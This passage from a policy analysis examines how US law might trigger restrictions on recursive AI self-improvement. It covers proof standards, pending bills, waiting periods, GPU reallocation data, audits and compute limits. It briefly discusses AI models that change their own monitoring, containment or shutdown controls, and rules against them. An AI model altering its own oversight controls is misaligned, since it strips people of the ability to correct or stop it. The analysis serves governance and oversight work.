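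If the law counts only the part of the pace due to AI, the chance of exceeding 2 falls. If AI causes 80% of the excess, its part is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or 1.67 if the causes multiply instead of adding. In the additive version, the total pace would have to exceed 2.25 for AI's part to exceed 2, which has about a 20% chance. If AI causes 50% of the excess, the total would have to exceed 3, which has about a 1% chance.

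The outcome then depends on who has to prove what, and how convincingly:

| Who bears the burden | Certainty required | Total pace (40% chance of exceeding 2) | AI's part (20% chance of exceeding 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show a doubling | More than 50% | No restriction | No restriction |
| Regulator must show a doubling | 75% | No restriction | No restriction |
| Company must show no doubling | More than 50% | No restriction | No restriction |
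| Company must show no doubling | 75% | Restriction | No restriction |
| Company must show no doubling | 95% | Restriction | Restriction |

Most US civil cases use the "more than 50%" standard, and under it the company wins no matter who has the burden of proof. Lawyers often put the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence" at around 75%. Under that standard, a law that counted the total pace would restrict the company only if the company had the burden of proof. Licensing systems usually put the burden on the company. For example, a drug maker has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

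These odds leave out a major source of uncertainty, the choice of analysis method. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices, so each side in a dispute could find an expert with a defensible number that supports its case. A law could prevent this by naming the index, the benchmarks and the statistical method. But the benchmarks would soon become too easy for new models, and the regulator would have to replace them while companies argued about the replacements.

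Errors would be common even if everyone agreed on the method. METR's interval implies an average spread of about 16%. If estimates typically miss by that much, a company with a true pace of 1.8 would measure above 2 about a quarter of the time, and one with a true pace of 2.2 would measure below 2 about as often.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the cost of each error. A government that wants to minimize expected harm should act when

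chance of a doubling > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If there is a 40% chance that a doubling is real, halting research makes sense if missing a real doubling would be more than 1.5 times as bad as halting for nothing. At 20%, it would have to be more than 4 times as bad. Whether people think either condition is met will depend largely on whether they find it plausible that runaway AI research could end in catastrophe, and better measurement alone would not settle that disagreement. A reporting duty is much easier to justify. If an unnecessary report does a fiftieth as much harm as missing a real doubling, a 2% chance is enough to require a report.

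### What sets off the current proposals

The main proposals avoid these difficulties by not using a measured speedup at all.

In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the summary he gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and auditors inside every leading company would report to it.

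The phrase "recursively improve themselves" in Khanna's ban could cover very different systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reports that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training, which the ban could already cover if read broadly. If the phrase means only models that design their successors without people, the ban would cover nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI has reported. The agency would have to settle which reading applies when it writes the rules.

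*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a different trigger. It outlines legislation with five parts, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and may extend that over time.

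The waiting period would start when a company trained a significantly more capable model, so nobody would have to estimate how much AI has sped up research. But the law would have to define "significantly more capable". If it meant 5 points on an index, a company gaining 29 points a year could finish a new version every six weeks, each about 3.3 points better than the last, and never have to wait. The law could prevent this by requiring every version to be compared with the last model that had completed its waiting period, so that the second new version would exceed the 5-point threshold.

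OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This duty would apply to every company the law covers, with no further trigger. In a commentary on OpenAI's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objects that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence and leaves their prerequisites unstated. For example, companies can't produce comparable reports until they agree on what to measure. OpenAI reports agent-workdays and Anthropic reports how many tasks Claude leads, and nobody can convert one into the other.

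The Institute for Security and Technology has started a project with an $875,000 grant to find thresholds of its own because, according to its announcement, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Such a trigger would depend on how a company arranges its research, such as whether a person approves each step. An auditor could observe this arrangement, but a company could also stage it.

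Two other bills in Congress show how much triggers can differ. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. MeriTalk reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would apply to the largest developers, whatever their models can do. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would require them to be able to shut down their systems and to report incidents.

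| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | A model that improves itself or changes its own controls | Ban until an agency approves |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next |
| OpenAI's tracking duty | Being a covered company | Public reports |
| Jackson's approach | How a company sets up AI development | Stronger safeguards |
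| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No threshold | Federal tracking, testing and requests for data |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Enactment for the pause, superhuman capability for the permanent ban | A temporary pause and a permanent ban |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Being one of the largest developers | Shutdown ability and incident reports |

The existing laws closest to this subject are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Hyperdimensional describes both as requiring large developers to document catastrophic risks and their measures against them. This includes risks from models that only the developers' own staff use. The companies decide the details themselves, and by this account neither law sets a threshold for acceleration.

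SB 53 may still give one of these measures some legal force indirectly. Hyperdimensional points out that the law now requires OpenAI to follow the safety policy it had published voluntarily for years. If a company's published policy contains a speedup threshold, the company could violate the law by breaking the promises attached to that threshold. But the company chooses the threshold and its wording, and California has no procedure for checking compliance in advance.

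Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an AI safety group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 and suggested that the company could owe millions of dollars in fines. Hyperdimensional takes no position on the accusation, but uses it to argue that ambiguous policies need a trusted institution to interpret them, because otherwise people argue about them on the internet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's position that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Under such a law, a company could eventually face several thresholds at once. If the trigger were a pace of progress and states used different baselines, the company would need a separate calculation for each. A reporting standard that every state accepted would avoid much of this duplication.

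### A model or a company

A law also has to specify whether its restrictions cover one model or everything a company does. OpenAI published data on this in September. On August 7, it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

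These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs. Out of every 1,000 GPUs, the number used for Astra-class models fell from roughly 255 to 104, while the number used for other models rose from 745 to 873, so the total fell only to about 977. OpenAI concludes that some work moved to other models, and its researchers also described finding new uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

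This suggests that a restriction on one model mostly changes what a company works on. However, the data cover only one week and one kind of training. Most of the GPUs used for Astra work in the preceding weeks went to testing safety and security improvements, so the drop was not only in capability research. An experiment on a weaker model may also teach researchers less, even if it uses as many chips.

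A waiting period for new models has the same loophole. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided an extra year or two, but the 60-day wait provides only about a third of a year.

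The result depends on a forecasting model that its creators hurriedly revised after METR's findings, so the exact number of days means little. The mechanism is more convincing because OpenAI's chips moved in much the same way. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even on Häggström's optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, the waits would total only 84 days.

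A restriction on the whole company would leave it no unrestricted model to switch to, but it could also stop work on safety or on products unrelated to the danger. Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of this problem by letting safety and security staff use the new model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company could also try to escape the rule by moving research to a subsidiary or a contractor, so the law would have to cover them too.

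The choice of measure helps determine whether a law should apply to models or companies. A law can't sensibly limit a single model because of a company's pace of progress, but it could use a time horizon, which is measured for each model. The most workable arrangement is probably to test models but apply the resulting duties to the company's research program, including any older models that staff use in place of the restricted one.

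### Reports and audits

Since the measures are too uncertain to justify a ban by themselves, a law could attach lighter duties to them. It could require companies to publish a few measures in a standard form every quarter and to have an outside audit after a large change. All of Field's interviewees prioritized letting the government and the public see more of what companies are doing, though they disagreed about thresholds.

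A company also has less incentive to cheat under a reporting duty than under a ban. Reporting 1.9 instead of 2 would spare it the time and embarrassment of an audit, rather than the loss of its next product. The law could separately penalize companies for falsifying figures. This penalty is easier to apply than a limit on speed because a regulator only needs to show that the company's records contradict its report.

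But without audits, the public would have to trust the companies' reports. Hyperdimensional compares this to a law that would require Walmart to publish its income without anyone checking the number. It estimates, with AI help, that audit fees for US public companies average less than 0.1% of revenue. The post proposes private organizations that would verify AI companies' claims under federal oversight. These organizations could fail by becoming too close to the industry, letting their work become a formality or costing new companies too much.

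Evaluators' independence is already a concern. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A statutory auditor could instead demand access and give a regulator the full findings, even if competitors saw only a summary. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators with similar access, whom Parekh compares to bank supervisors.

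Early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required audits, but lawmakers removed those provisions. Hyperdimensional argues that removing them was probably right at the time, because the drafts did not specify who would perform the audits, what qualifications the auditors would need, or who would check their work. Any new bill that requires audits would have to specify all three.

### Several indicators, specific activities and compute

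Combining indicators can reduce errors. Suppose a law uses three, each of which has a 25% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is enough | 58% | 2% |
| At least two of the three | 16% | 16% |
| All three | 2% | 58% |

A law could use the first rule to require a report and the second to require an audit. But the measures' errors overlap. A staff survey and a work log can both overstate the value of code written quickly, and two capability indexes can share benchmarks. Indicators of different kinds, such as a research test, a record of human oversight and the pace of progress, would be more useful. Some of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics are candidates, but a longer list also gives a company more figures to dispute.

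A law can restrict specific activities without estimating how much AI speeds up research. It could bar AI systems from changing their own monitoring or starting a large training run without human approval. Khanna's ban on models that alter their own shutdown controls is one such rule. Auditors can check the logs for violations, and employees can tell in advance what the law prohibits.

Rules about research activities protect specific controls better than they limit the overall pace of research, because people can approve an action without understanding it and research does not divide neatly into permitted and forbidden kinds. For example, a better way to detect errors in training data might help with both safety and capabilities. If a law imposed a waiting period but exempted safety work, a company would have a reason to describe such projects as safety work.

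Limits on computing power also avoid the problem of attribution. Chips are physical, so an inspector can count them more easily than ideas. A limit on each training run would not cover experiments, which used far more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did. A limit on a company's total research compute would cover both and leave less room to substitute one model for another.

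A limit on experiment compute makes more sense as a way to slow AI research than as a way to detect acceleration. It could offset a speedup that no one had measured. With Redwood Research's constants, halving experiment compute would cancel the effect of a labor uplift of about 1.8 on algorithmic progress. But the limit would loosen as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would provide three times as much effective compute after one year. A company could also evade the limit by labeling research as customer service or renting chips through someone else.

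Liability is another option that needs no threshold. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it is little help if the harm is irreversible.

### The objections about timing and vagueness

A trigger based on results could respond too late. Suppose a company's pace doubles on January 1 and stays there, and the law uses its average pace over the previous 12 months. The average reaches 1.5 times the old pace at the end of June and 2 times only at the end of December. By then the company has made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. The company may also have used a model for months before anyone measured it.

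A shorter period would detect the change sooner, but the measurement would be noisier. If models arrive at regular intervals, halving the period makes the measured slope nearly three times as uncertain. It would be better to attach modest duties to measures that change earlier, such as agent tests and work logs, and to keep the pace of progress as a check on them. The law could also use forecasts, as Anthropic's policy does when it counts an expected doubling. Forecasts are easy to dispute, so they are better suited to triggering an audit than a ban.

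*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines how US courts might treat limits on AI development, warns that administrative procedure may also be too slow for the technology. An agency would need clear authority from Congress to impose an approval system, because courts are unlikely to find such a major power in an older, general law. Congress could shorten the delay by approving the kinds of measures in advance and letting the agency update the tests.

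Vague terms create a different risk, because US courts can strike down a law if people can't tell what it prohibits. Courts are stricter when the law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. A duty not to help a company "substantially accelerate" its research would be much harder for an engineer to follow than a duty not to turn off a monitoring program, since the engineer can't see the whole company's progress.

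Requiring proof that someone acted knowingly would help, and so would a procedure for asking the agency whether a project needs approval. The law could reserve criminal penalties for clear acts and use civil ones for anything that depends on an estimate. Regulators and courts apply open-ended words such as "reasonable" and "substantial" in other fields, but they usually rely on detailed rules and earlier cases, which don't yet exist for AI acceleration.

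Speech law is another obstacle for some designs. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. They expect courts to accept an approval system for models if it has proper safeguards, such as clear rules on what companies are entitled to and when. Requiring research findings to be kept secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Rules on how a company runs or deploys a model therefore seem more likely to survive a legal challenge than rules on what its researchers may discover or publish.
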